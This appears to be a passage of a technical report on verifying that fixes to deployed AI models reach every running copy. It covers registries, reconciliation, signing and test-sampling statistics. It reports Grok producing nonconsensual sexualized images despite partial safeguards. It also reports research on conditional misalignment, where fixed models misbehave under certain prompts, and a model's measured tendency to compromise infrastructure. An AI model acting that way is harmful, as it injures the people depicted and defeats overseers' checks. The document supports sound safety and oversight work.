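The evidence that the faults had ended was modest. On September 12, ten minutes after adding Opus 3 to the incident log, Anthropic wrote that it saw no ongoing issues. It kept monitoring for five days and then closed the incident. Its monitoring had largely missed the faults in August, so finding no problems during those five days would have been stronger evidence if Anthropic had first shown that its tests could detect them. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service.

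### Three faults in Claude Code, March to April 2026

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 came from changes to the product around the model. They also affected two related Anthropic products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
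| Earlier reasoning deleted from idle sessions, by mistake on every later turn | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each change affected different people. The lower default applied to anyone who didn't choose a setting, which was most users. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a developer who resumed one would have found the tool forgetful and repetitive.

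The timing of the changes also made it hard to judge from complaints whether a fix had worked. When Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, the deletion bug was still active, so some users would have seen little improvement. Anthropic fixed that bug on April 10, but the new instruction lowered quality again on April 16. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

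Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the deletion bug. According to Anthropic, two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One was a server-side change to message queuing that ran only for staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

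One of Anthropic's promised remedies is to have more employees use the exact public build. This removes differences in the client software, but a server-side experiment that only employees receive would still give them a different configuration from customers.

The instruction to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, combined with other prompt changes, made Claude Code worse at programming. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran broader tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

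Anthropic says all three problems ended on April 20, when it released version 2.1.116. Users still had to install it, and installing it may not have fixed sessions that were already open, because the deletion bug lasted until the running program closed. Anthropic's account doesn't give the share of users who had updated.

### Limits on Grok's sexualized images, January to March 2026

In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, let users edit photos with xAI's chatbot Grok. Many used it to undress people in photos without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

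The first limits on Grok's image generation did not apply everywhere people could use it. They could tag its account on X, which replied in public, or use Grok inside X, on its own website or in a separate app. On January 9, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make images, while the separate app still made them for free.

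X announced stricter measures on January 14. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. X also blocked users from generating such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" where they are illegal. These descriptions cover Grok on X but not Grok's website or separate app.

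*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, found that about half of the images Grok's account produced on X around the New Year showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. That measurement came no later than the day of X's announcement, so the earlier subscription requirement may explain some of the drop. AI Forensics also found that Grok's website and app could still produce images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity.

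Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. The drop could be chance in samples this small, and xAI didn't answer questions about what it had changed. Grok's public account on X was by then producing far fewer such images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

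Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on January 20, Grok refused a request from Euronews for a sexual image and said xAI had installed blocks. One refusal is weak evidence that the blocks worked, because at the rate Reuters measured a week later, Grok would have refused about one request in three anyway. Grok's explanation adds little, because a chatbot can describe a safeguard that doesn't work or isn't active everywhere.

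The strongest challenge to xAI's account came in a Dutch court, where Offlimits, an organization that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X. At a hearing on March 12, xAI's lawyers said that strict safeguards had been in place since January 20. According to Jahangir, xAI and X had written to Offlimits on March 9, categorically denying that Grok could still produce such images. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video of a real person from a single photo.

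That video was enough to cast doubt on the companies' claim that such images were impossible, regardless of how often the safeguards failed. The court also noticed that xAI contradicted itself by arguing both that Grok could no longer produce child sexual abuse material and that no company could guarantee this completely.

On March 26 the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok-generated sexual deepfakes. Golunova (2026) reports in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked. If they don't comply with the ban, the penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

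The video doesn't show why the safeguards failed. Offlimits may have used a version of Grok that lacked them, or they may have been present and failed to block the request. Engineers would fix the first problem by extending the safeguards to that version, and the second by improving them. The January comparison between X and Grok's website is better evidence of a gap in coverage, because the same kind of image was much rarer on one than on the other.

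X's risk reports had a similar gap. EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. She describes Grok as a service with three variants and argues that platforms should not be able to choose which of their integrated services to include in their reports.

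No regulator has established an end date for the problem. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed X's announced measures on January 15 but continued to investigate what the company was doing. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

### Comparing the causes

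The Grok case was a safety failure, since the images harmed the people in them and some were illegal. Both Anthropic incidents were quality faults that made Claude a worse assistant but didn't make it produce dangerous content. The GPT-4o case falls between the two, since OpenAI first treated it as a problem with the model's personality, then acknowledged that validating anger and encouraging impulsive acts could endanger users' mental health. The Knight case was an operational failure with a financial cost.

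| Case | Why the fault persisted or spread | Evidence that it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Missed server, then a rollback to unsafe code | Orders stopped |
| GPT-4o | Rollback in stages over about a day | Company statement about traffic |
| Claude, 2025 | Separate rollouts on each cloud; one affected model overlooked | Five days of monitoring |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Three separate changes that affected different users; some fixes needed a client update | Release of a corrected version |
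| Grok | Limits that covered X but not Grok's website and app | None that a court or regulator has accepted |

Only Knight's failure began with a server that the release had missed. A list of the version on each server would have revealed the problem before the market opened. The same list would have helped OpenAI track its rollback, but it would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug, because engineers had installed the version they intended. For Grok, the list would have had to include every way of reaching the model and the safeguards on each.

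In the four AI cases, complaints or tests from outside the company played a large part in exposing the fault. Complaints are a reasonable way to detect quality faults, because people who get bad answers have a reason to report them. They work less well for flattery, which some users enjoy, as OpenAI's trial before release suggested. They work worst for a fault like Grok's, because the person who asked for the image got what they wanted and the person in the photo may never learn that the image exists. A fall in user complaints is very weak evidence that a fix for that kind of fault has reached every copy.

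## How can a lab list its copies and the version each one runs?

AI labs usually keep a model registry of the versions they have approved. To check that a fix reached every copy, a lab also needs a live inventory of the version each copy has loaded. Such an inventory would have revealed Knight Capital's outdated server.

### What a model registry stores

A registry entry starts with a name and a version number. In MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, the first model saved under a name becomes version 1, and each later one gets the next number. Every version links to the training run or other work that produced it, so engineers can look up the data and settings. They can also attach tags such as "validation_status:approved" and give one version an alias such as "champion".

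SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, groups models that address the same problem, according to AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry*. Each version has an approval status. In AWS's example, a new version starts as "PendingManualApproval", and a person or a script can change the status. "Approved" may therefore mean that someone reviewed the model, or only that a test score passed a threshold.

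On Google's Vertex AI, one version of a model must always have the alias "default", and Google uses that version when someone doesn't specify another. If an engineer deletes the default version, the alias moves to the next most recent one, according to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*. Deleting a corrected version by mistake could therefore make the faulty one the default without anyone choosing it.

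The most useful entries for checking a fix are the hash of the weights and, for a derivative, the name of the parent model. Engineers may have to add these themselves, which they can do with tags. The fields that Databricks' *Model Alias* lists for a model version include the storage address of its files and the ID of its training run. The address alone isn't enough, because the files there can change.

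Even a complete registry can differ from what is running. If an engineer moves the "champion" alias from version 7 to version 8, a copy that looked up the alias when it started keeps version 7 in memory until it reloads. A researcher with access to the storage can also load a checkpoint directly, without using the registry. And a registry of models may not include the system prompt or the routing rules, which engineers often keep elsewhere.

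Some registries record where a model is deployed. According to documentation from the software company Chef, a Vertex AI model record includes pointers to the model's endpoints, or serving addresses, so an engineer can look up where a faulty version is deployed. The pointers presumably leave out copies set up outside Vertex AI.

An audit of the registry can miss the same gap. Prowler, a security scanner for cloud accounts, recommends registering every production model in SageMaker, requiring approval before deployment, and having at least one approved version in each group. A company could meet that last condition while its servers ran a version that nobody had approved.

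### Comparing each copy with the approved configuration

Engineers can find these differences through reconciliation, which means repeatedly comparing what is running with what should be running. For a model, the procedure could work like this:

1. The lab records the intended state, which is the approved hash of each part of the configuration for every deployment.
2. Each copy computes the hashes of what it has loaded and sends them to a central service every minute, with its own ID and the time.
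3. The service compares each report with the intended state.
4. The router stops sending requests to any copy whose hashes don't match, and to any silent copy, meaning one that has missed several reports in a row.
5. Engineers restart those copies with the approved configuration. The router sends them requests again only after a matching report.

In the second step, a copy must report what is in its memory, not what is on disk. Otherwise, server D in the medical chatbot example would pass. Computing the hash from the data as the server loads it is safer.

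Hashing a large model also takes time. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 700 gigabytes. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing it takes nearly six minutes, so a copy can't recompute the hash every minute. It can compute the hash once while loading and include the result in each report. If engineers later swap the weights in the running server, the swap has to trigger a new computation, or the copy will keep reporting the old hash.

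The same model can have several legitimate hashes, because quantizing the weights or rearranging them for a different chip changes the hash. A lab that uses three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, may need an approved hash for each. Otherwise, correct copies would fail the comparison every day, and staff might start ignoring the alerts, as Knight's staff ignored their 97 emails.

During a gradual release, the service has to accept both the old hash and the new one. If nobody removes the old hash afterwards, stale copies will pass every later comparison. When the release begins, the lab can prevent this by setting an expiry time for the old hash.

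Copies that send no reports are harder to deal with. A copy may have crashed, a firewall may be blocking its reports, or its software may be too old to send them. Copies with software that old are especially likely to lack the fix. But if the central service fails, every copy will appear to have stopped reporting, and removing them all would shut down the product. A lab could let the router remove up to 10% of copies automatically and require a person to approve any further removals.

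OpenAI made a stricter choice for its most capable research models. Its Control Room system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the models' output stops too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That rule is easier to accept for research, where an outage delays employees' work, than for a service the public relies on.

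Engineers should shut down any copy they don't plan to repair, because a program that has the copy's direct address may still be able to use it. The reports come from software on the copy itself, so a bug or an intruder could make that software send the approved hash even when the copy has loaded something else. Reports signed by the hardware are harder to fake.

### Finding copies that are not on the list

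The central service detects a silent copy by checking which copies on its list have not sent a report, so it will miss a copy that is not on the list and doesn't send reports.

To find it, the lab needs records that people create for other reasons, whether or not anyone remembered to update the inventory. Four kinds are useful:

| Record | How it can reveal a copy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
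| Allocation of accelerators (the chips that run models) | A job holds chips that no listed copy accounts for | Copies on machines outside the lab's own clusters |
| Network traffic | Programs exchange requests and answers with an unlisted address | Idle copies; traffic that never crosses the lab's network |
| Billing | The company is paying for cloud machines that no listed team uses | Copies that a contractor or customer pays for |
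| Access logs for weights | An unlisted account or machine has read the checkpoint | Copies made from another copy; reads older than the oldest saved log |

Accelerator records are a good place to start because a large model can't run without many expensive chips. They work less well for a small model, which might fit on a single chip inside a machine that the lab assigned to another job.

Access logs cover copies anywhere, including those on rented machines, as long as the weights came from the lab's storage. But they only show that someone read the file, so they can't confirm that a copy is still running. They can also miss a server that copied its weights from another server's memory, as NVIDIA's Dynamo allows. To check a fix, engineers should search for reads of both the old and new checkpoints, starting from the day the old one was created.

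A lab can also use two independent records to estimate roughly how many deployments are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose accelerator records list 50 deployments, access logs list 40, and 38 appear in both. The logs therefore include 38 of the 50 deployments in the accelerator records, or 76%. If they include the same share of all deployments, the total is 40 divided by 0.76, or about 53. The two records together list 52 different deployments, so about one is probably missing from both.

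The estimate assumes that appearing in one record doesn't change a deployment's chance of appearing in the other, which is often false. A copy that a contractor received on a disk and runs on a private machine will probably appear in neither record, and if there are many such copies, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

### A worked example with ten deployments

Suppose a lab has corrected a harmful behavior from configuration 11 in configuration 12. The lab's inventory lists nine deployments with 130 copies, and each copy uses eight accelerators. A tenth deployment is missing from the inventory.

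| Deployment | Copies | Configuration reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API, United States | 40 | 12 | Fixed |
| Public API, Europe | 20 | 12 | Fixed |
| Public API, Asia | 15 | 12 | Fixed |
| Chat app | 30 | 12 | Fixed |
| Reserve region | 10 | 11 | Stale |
| Staff assistant | 4 | 12 | Fixed |
| Safety testing | 3 | 12 | Fixed |
| Automatic grading of answers | 6 | 12 | Fixed |
| Customer trial | 2 | No report | Silent, and stale when engineers inspect it |
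| Research comparison | 1 | Not on the list | Unlisted, running 11 |

The registry correctly lists configuration 12 as approved, but this doesn't help to find the problem. The first round of reports shows 118 of the 130 listed copies running configuration 12, so coverage by copies appears to be 90.8%.

The reserve region is easy to find because its ten copies report the wrong hash. The release script had skipped regions with no traffic.

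A firewall blocks the customer trial's reports, so the router stops sending requests to the trial. Engineers log in and find it running configuration 11. It could just as easily have been running configuration 12, and then the rule about silent copies would have interrupted the customer's work unnecessarily. The engineers update both deployments, open the firewall to the reports and run the comparison again. All 130 listed copies now match, so the inventory shows 100% coverage.

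An engineer then checks the accelerators. The inventory accounts for 1,040 of them (130 times 8), but the program that assigns accelerators to jobs shows 1,064 in use for serving models, 24 more than the inventory. Sixteen of the extra accelerators run an unrelated image model. The other eight run a job that a researcher started four months ago to compare old and new answers. The access logs show that the researcher's account read the checkpoint for configuration 11 on the day the job started.

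True coverage was therefore 130 out of 131 copies, or 99.2%. The researcher may have a good reason to keep the old version, such as comparing it with the new one to test the fix. The lab can list the copy in the inventory as an approved exception, restrict who can use it and set a date to shut it down. Coverage stays at 99.2%, but the lab now knows where the unfixed copy is.

If the researcher had used a rented cloud machine, the accelerator count would have matched, and the engineer might have stopped looking. The access logs would still have shown the download, and the company's cloud bill might have shown whether the machine was still running.

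### Why internal copies belong on the list

Four of the ten deployments in the example serve only the lab's own staff and systems. They belong on the list even though customers can't reach them, because an internal copy can do harm if it can run programs or reach other computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended the safeguards on its public models to all internal evaluations. OpenAI later measured its models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure during one such evaluation and found that using ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model and connects it to tools) could reduce that tendency by a factor of more than 100.

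A list that gave only the hash of the weights would not have shown this difference. For internal copies, the list also has to record the prompt, the harness and the monitoring.

The approved configuration for an internal copy may reasonably differ from the public one. OpenAI ran the evaluations with fewer safeguards to learn what the models could do. Reconciliation can handle this if the intended state lists which safeguards are off, who approved that and what protects other systems while they are off. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools and most other uses, according to EconoTimes.

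### What a signed model proves

An operator can use a digital signature to check, before loading a model, that its files are the ones the lab published. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. The signing program hashes each file in the model, including the weights and settings, and the publisher signs a single list of the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the list, recompute the hashes and detect a change to any file.

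The signature doesn't show that the model is current. In the worked example, the lab itself published the faulty version, configuration 11, so that version would have a valid signature, and a server that checks only signatures would load it. Setting a minimum permitted version would block it if the version number is in one of the signed files. A signature on stored files also doesn't prove that a running copy has loaded them, so the lab still needs the reports.

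Model signing is fairly new. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labeled "Alpha", meaning early software. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle site are adopting it. Both distribute models for other people to run, so signatures there help users check a download, but the publisher can't use them to find out where the model went.

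Other groups want signatures to cover more. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, the descriptive information that goes with its files. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, proposes tying signing keys to particular running copies and signing each answer.

### What an AI bill of materials proves

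An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find out whether a newly discovered security flaw affects their products. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX to cover datasets and other products of training. To check the result, they compared it with regulations and six industrial uses, held interviews, and ran a case study at a company.

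These lists are most useful when a fault lies in a shared component. Suppose a lab finds that a safety classifier misses dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, and 30 of its products might contain that classifier. If each product has an accurate bill of materials, an engineer can search for the classifier's version number and find the products that need the fix. A list that names a model's parent can help find derivatives in the same way. But a bill of materials describes a release, not how many copies of it are running, and its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it.

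A lab can make its list more reliable by generating it automatically. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a tool that produces a signed list during training, including hashes, so that nobody can later change it undetected. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that combines existing development records with text from a language model. Its developers had not yet tried it on real development systems. A lab would presumably need to check the language model's text before relying on it to trace a fix.

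Few organizations use AI bills of materials so far. *AIBoMGen* attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and competing formats that don't always work together. The documentation needed to produce these bills is also sparse. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from records of 2.9 million public models, and generated a bill of materials for each from its public information. Every bill had the required fields, which cover basic identification, but information on limitations and safety risks was often sparse or missing. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the results don't show how many publishers provide one.

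Governments have begun to encourage the use of bills of materials for AI, which list a system's components. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published guidance on the minimum contents of these lists. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the guidance calls such a list "not sufficient" on its own and recommends connecting it to tools that track security flaws. To trace a behavior fix, a lab would also have to connect the list to its live inventory, so that an engineer who finds a faulty component can see which running copies contain it.

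## How many tests would show that no unfixed copy is left?

A lab can also look for unfixed copies by sending the service prompts that used to trigger the fault. If the old behavior appears, a copy may have missed the fix. The tests can also miss an unfixed copy, and the chance of that depends on how many tests the lab runs, which copies they reach and which prompts they use.

### The basic formula

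Suppose a share s of requests reaches stale copies, and a stale copy shows the fault with probability r each time it gets the test prompt. We assume for now that fixed copies never show it. A test finds the fault only if it reaches a stale copy and that copy shows the fault, which has probability sr, so it misses with probability 1 − sr. If n tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, they all miss with probability (1 − sr)ⁿ.

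For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the lab needs (1 − sr)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sr), rounded up to a whole number.

The table uses the 16% and 0.8% from Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, and a smaller share for comparison.

| Share of requests reaching stale copies (s) | Chance that a stale copy fails (r) | Tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
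| 16% | 100% | 18 |
| 0.8% | 100% | 373 |
| 0.18% | 100% | 1,663 |
| 0.8% | 5% | 7,488 |

When sr is small, n is roughly 3 / (sr), because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − sr) is close to −sr. Halving either the stale share or the failure probability doubles the number of tests needed.

### When fixed copies sometimes fail too

Many fixes make a behavior rarer without eliminating it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a safety patch that cut Llama-3-8B's share of toxic answers on a set of difficult prompts from 85.8% to 23.3%. If a service used that patch, a toxic answer to one of those prompts would be poor evidence of an unfixed copy, because fixed copies also give toxic answers almost a quarter of the time. The lab would have to check whether failures are more frequent than they would be if every copy had the fix.

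Suppose a fix cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.5%, and 0.8% of requests still reach stale copies. The calculation has four steps:

1. If every copy has the fix, the overall failure rate is p₀ = 0.5%.
2. If 0.8% of requests reach stale copies, the rate is p₁ = 0.992 × 0.5% + 0.008 × 5% = 0.536%.
3. The lab accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the stale copies. On a normal curve, these correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations.
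4. The number of requests is n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]². With these rates, that is (0.1775 / 0.00036)², or about 243,000.

In 243,000 requests, the lab would expect 1,215 failures if every copy had the fix and about 1,302 if 0.8% of requests reached stale copies. It would treat more than about 1,272 failures as a sign that stale copies remain.

Even this figure assumes that the lab knows the 0.5% rate exactly. If the lab has to measure that rate on copies it knows are fixed, it needs about 490,000 requests to those copies and another 490,000 to the live service. A small error in the assumed rate could also make a fully corrected service look as if it had stale copies, which would happen if the true rate for fixed copies were 0.54%.

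By the same formula, detecting a 0.8% stale share for the Llama patch would take about 44,000 requests. If the patch had eliminated toxic answers, 435 would have been enough.

Disease surveys have a similar problem when a test wrongly flags healthy individuals. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers surveys meant to show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of a population is infected. If the test wrongly flags 4% of healthy individuals, a region with no infection would pass only 8.7% of the time with 100 samples, but 93.2% with 7,500. A fully corrected AI service could likewise fail a small test because its fixed copies still produce some failures.

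### Testing copies instead of traffic

Engineers inside the lab need fewer tests if they send the prompts directly to each copy. Google's *Practical Alerting* describes a tool called Prober that can test either a service's public address or the servers behind its load balancer. Google may use it on both at once, which helps engineers locate a failure.

Suppose 125 copies share the traffic equally and one is stale, so 0.8% of requests reach it. If a stale copy always fails the test, 125 prompts, one to each copy, will find it. Tests through the public address need 373 prompts to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, because random requests reach some copies several times and others not at all.

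Even a partial check needs fewer tests if it never tests the same copy twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses the example of a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, an inspector who never repeats an animal needs to test 63 for a 95% chance of finding an infection. An inspector who picks at random from all 100 each time, and so may repeat animals, needs 99 tests. The same numbers apply to 100 copies of a model, three of them unfixed.

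Direct tests reduce the number of tests needed by much more when fixed copies sometimes fail. Tests of traffic mix failures from one stale copy with failures from 124 fixed ones, so the lab has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.536% from one of 0.5%. With direct tests, it only has to distinguish 5% from 0.5%.

For example, engineers could send 60 prompts to each copy and retest any copy that fails at least twice. The stale copy has an 81% chance of failing at least twice, and each fixed copy has less than a 4% chance, so four or five fixed copies would probably need a retest too. In a retest of 200 prompts, a fixed copy fails once on average and a stale one ten times, so a cutoff of five failures nearly always separates them. The procedure takes about 8,600 prompts, compared with 243,000 for traffic, and has a 79% chance of finding the stale copy.

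Testing each copy directly can take almost as many prompts as testing traffic. If fixed copies never fail and a stale copy fails 5% of the time, direct testing takes 59 prompts per copy, or 7,375 for all 125, compared with 7,488 for testing traffic. But direct tests also identify the faulty copy and can reach a reserve copy that currently gets no requests.

Testing every machine is practical even for a very large company. Meta (2025) looks for chips that silently produce wrong results, a fault that affects about one device in a thousand. One of its tools tests machines during maintenance and covers all of them every 45 to 60 days. Another runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the machines in days. Meta repeats the tests because a device may start failing only after months of use. A lab would have a similar reason to repeat its tests, since a rollback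 or a restart can bring back an old configuration.

Direct tests still miss unlisted servers and any fault in the router or the answer cache, so a lab also needs some tests of ordinary traffic.

### When repeated tests reach the same copy

The basic formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching a stale copy. Sticky routing breaks this assumption by keeping a whole session on one copy, so 373 prompts in one session test only that copy. With a stale share of 0.8% and r = 100%, the chance of finding the fault is 0.8% instead of the 95% the formula gives.

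Routers can also group requests from separate sessions so that prompts with the same opening can reuse stored computations. According to OpenAI's documentation, its routing depends partly on how busy each machine is and partly on a hash of the prompt's first tokens, including any tool definitions. Tests that start with the same system prompt will therefore tend to reach the same machine. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, some requests overflow to other machines when more than about 15 a minute share an opening. Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* describes a header for keeping a session's requests on the copy that holds its stored computations.

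Testers can reduce the problem by starting a new session for each test, changing the opening words, and using several accounts. They should also spread the tests over several days, because the share of requests reaching faulty servers can change by the hour. Changing the opening words can change how the model responds, so the lab should first check that the new wording still triggers the fault on a stale copy.

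Several prompts per session can still be worthwhile if a stale copy fails only occasionally. With s = 0.8%, r = 5% and ten prompts in each perfectly sticky session, the chance that a session finds the fault is 0.8% × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 0.32%. The lab needs 932 sessions, or 9,320 prompts in total, which is about a quarter more than the 7,488 independent tests. If stale copies always failed, the other nine prompts in each session would add nothing.

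### Dividing the tests among groups

A random sample of traffic can easily miss a small group of users who are all served by stale copies. Suppose business customers send 2% of requests, and all of those requests go to an old configuration that always fails the test. A random sample of 59 requests has a 30% chance of including none from business customers, while a single test from a business account would find the fault.

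Dividing the tests among groups in this way is called stratified sampling. Five divisions are useful for an AI service:

| Division | Why the fix might be missing or fail | How to direct a test |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The release skipped a region | Use each region's address |
| Hardware | Each type of chip needs its own version of the software | Send the prompt to a chosen group of servers, which usually requires inside access |
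| Product | The app, API and partner clouds use different prompts and filters | Ask through each of them |
| Language | The fix works only in some languages | Translate the prompt |
| Customer tier | Free and paying users get the fix at different times | Use an account of each type |

The lab first has to choose the smallest stale share it wants to detect in each group. To have a 95% chance of finding a 5% share when r = 100%, it needs 59 tests per group. Four regions, three types of chip, three products and three customer tiers make 108 possible groups, which would take 6,372 tests. Some of these combinations won't exist, which lowers the total.

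If all 108 groups pass, the lab can make the 95% claim about all of them at once. A group with a 5% stale share would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure, whatever happened in the other groups.

Also dividing the tests by language, with ten languages, would raise the total from 6,372 to 63,720. This is probably unnecessary for finding stale copies, because language usually doesn't determine which server answers. The lab can instead rotate the languages among the 6,372 tests, provided the translated prompts also trigger the fault on a stale copy. To find out whether the fix works in each language, it can run separate tests on one copy that it knows has the fix.

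When some tests fail, the lab has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of traffic, because a simple average over all the tests would give small groups too much weight. If 10% of the tests fail in a group that sends 2% of requests, and none fail elsewhere, the overall failure rate is 0.2%.

### Choosing the test prompts

The natural prompts to use for finding stale copies are those that caused the original failures. The best ones make stale copies fail often and fixed copies fail rarely. Engineers can identify them by keeping one isolated copy of the old configuration and running each candidate prompt many times on both versions. The example that needed 243,000 requests would need about 1,740 if the prompt made stale copies fail 60% of the time instead of 5%, and fixed copies still failed 0.5% of the time.

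Failures often cluster on a few inputs, so a search for better prompts can be worthwhile. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three models school math problems with varying names and numbers. In one problem about coffee, 86% of a model's failures occurred when the water part of the sugar-to-water ratio was 1. Their method starts with random variants, then samples more heavily from variants similar to the ones that failed. It weights the results to correct for the oversampling, so the final estimate still describes the full range of problems. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling. Harmful answers may cluster differently from math errors, but a lab could use the same approach on its isolated old copy.

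Known failures are much less useful for checking that the fix works, because engineers may have built the fix around them. To test that, the lab also needs paraphrases and held-out cases, which are examples of the fault that the engineers have never seen.

*PatchBench* expands each known failure into a practical set of tests by adding ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, three punctuation changes, one version with upper and lower case swapped, and three with spelling or grammar mistakes. Before any repair, the models refused 18% to 40% of these harmful prompts. After a repair, they refused 45% to 96%, depending on the model and the method, so even the best repair let through about one in 23.

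The set also includes ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the harmful one and five that reuse its key words. One repair raised the share of harmful prompts that Google's small Gemma model refused from 18% to 87%, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 99% to 28%. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown the improvement but not the drop.

Labs often use another model to judge the answers, and its mistakes can look like failures of the fix. In a check of the judge used for *PatchBench*, human reviewers identified 78 refusals, and the judge classified 11 of them (14%) as compliance. At that error rate, a model that refused every harmful request would appear to fail on about one request in seven. People should read the flagged answers before the lab concludes that a copy is unfixed.

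### Fixes that hold only for the tested prompts

Recent experiments show that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that taught it the behavior. Training a model on insecure computer code alone can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and researchers had proposed adding good examples as a remedy. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The remedy seemed to work on standard questions, with under 0.4% of answers misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. But when the team added an instruction to format answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for models whose training data was 20% insecure code.

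They also tried repairing a model after the bad training, which is closer to what a lab does when it finds a fault. After 10,000 good examples, misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions, but with the coding instruction the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. By the basic formula, a tester would need about 730 prompts with the instruction, or about 7,300 without it, to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer.

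Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model learns to show it only when asked. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar or opposite to the one used in training could bring the behavior back. They trained models on answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Some models later identified themselves as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

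When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests, the model did better on that test but not on held-out ones.

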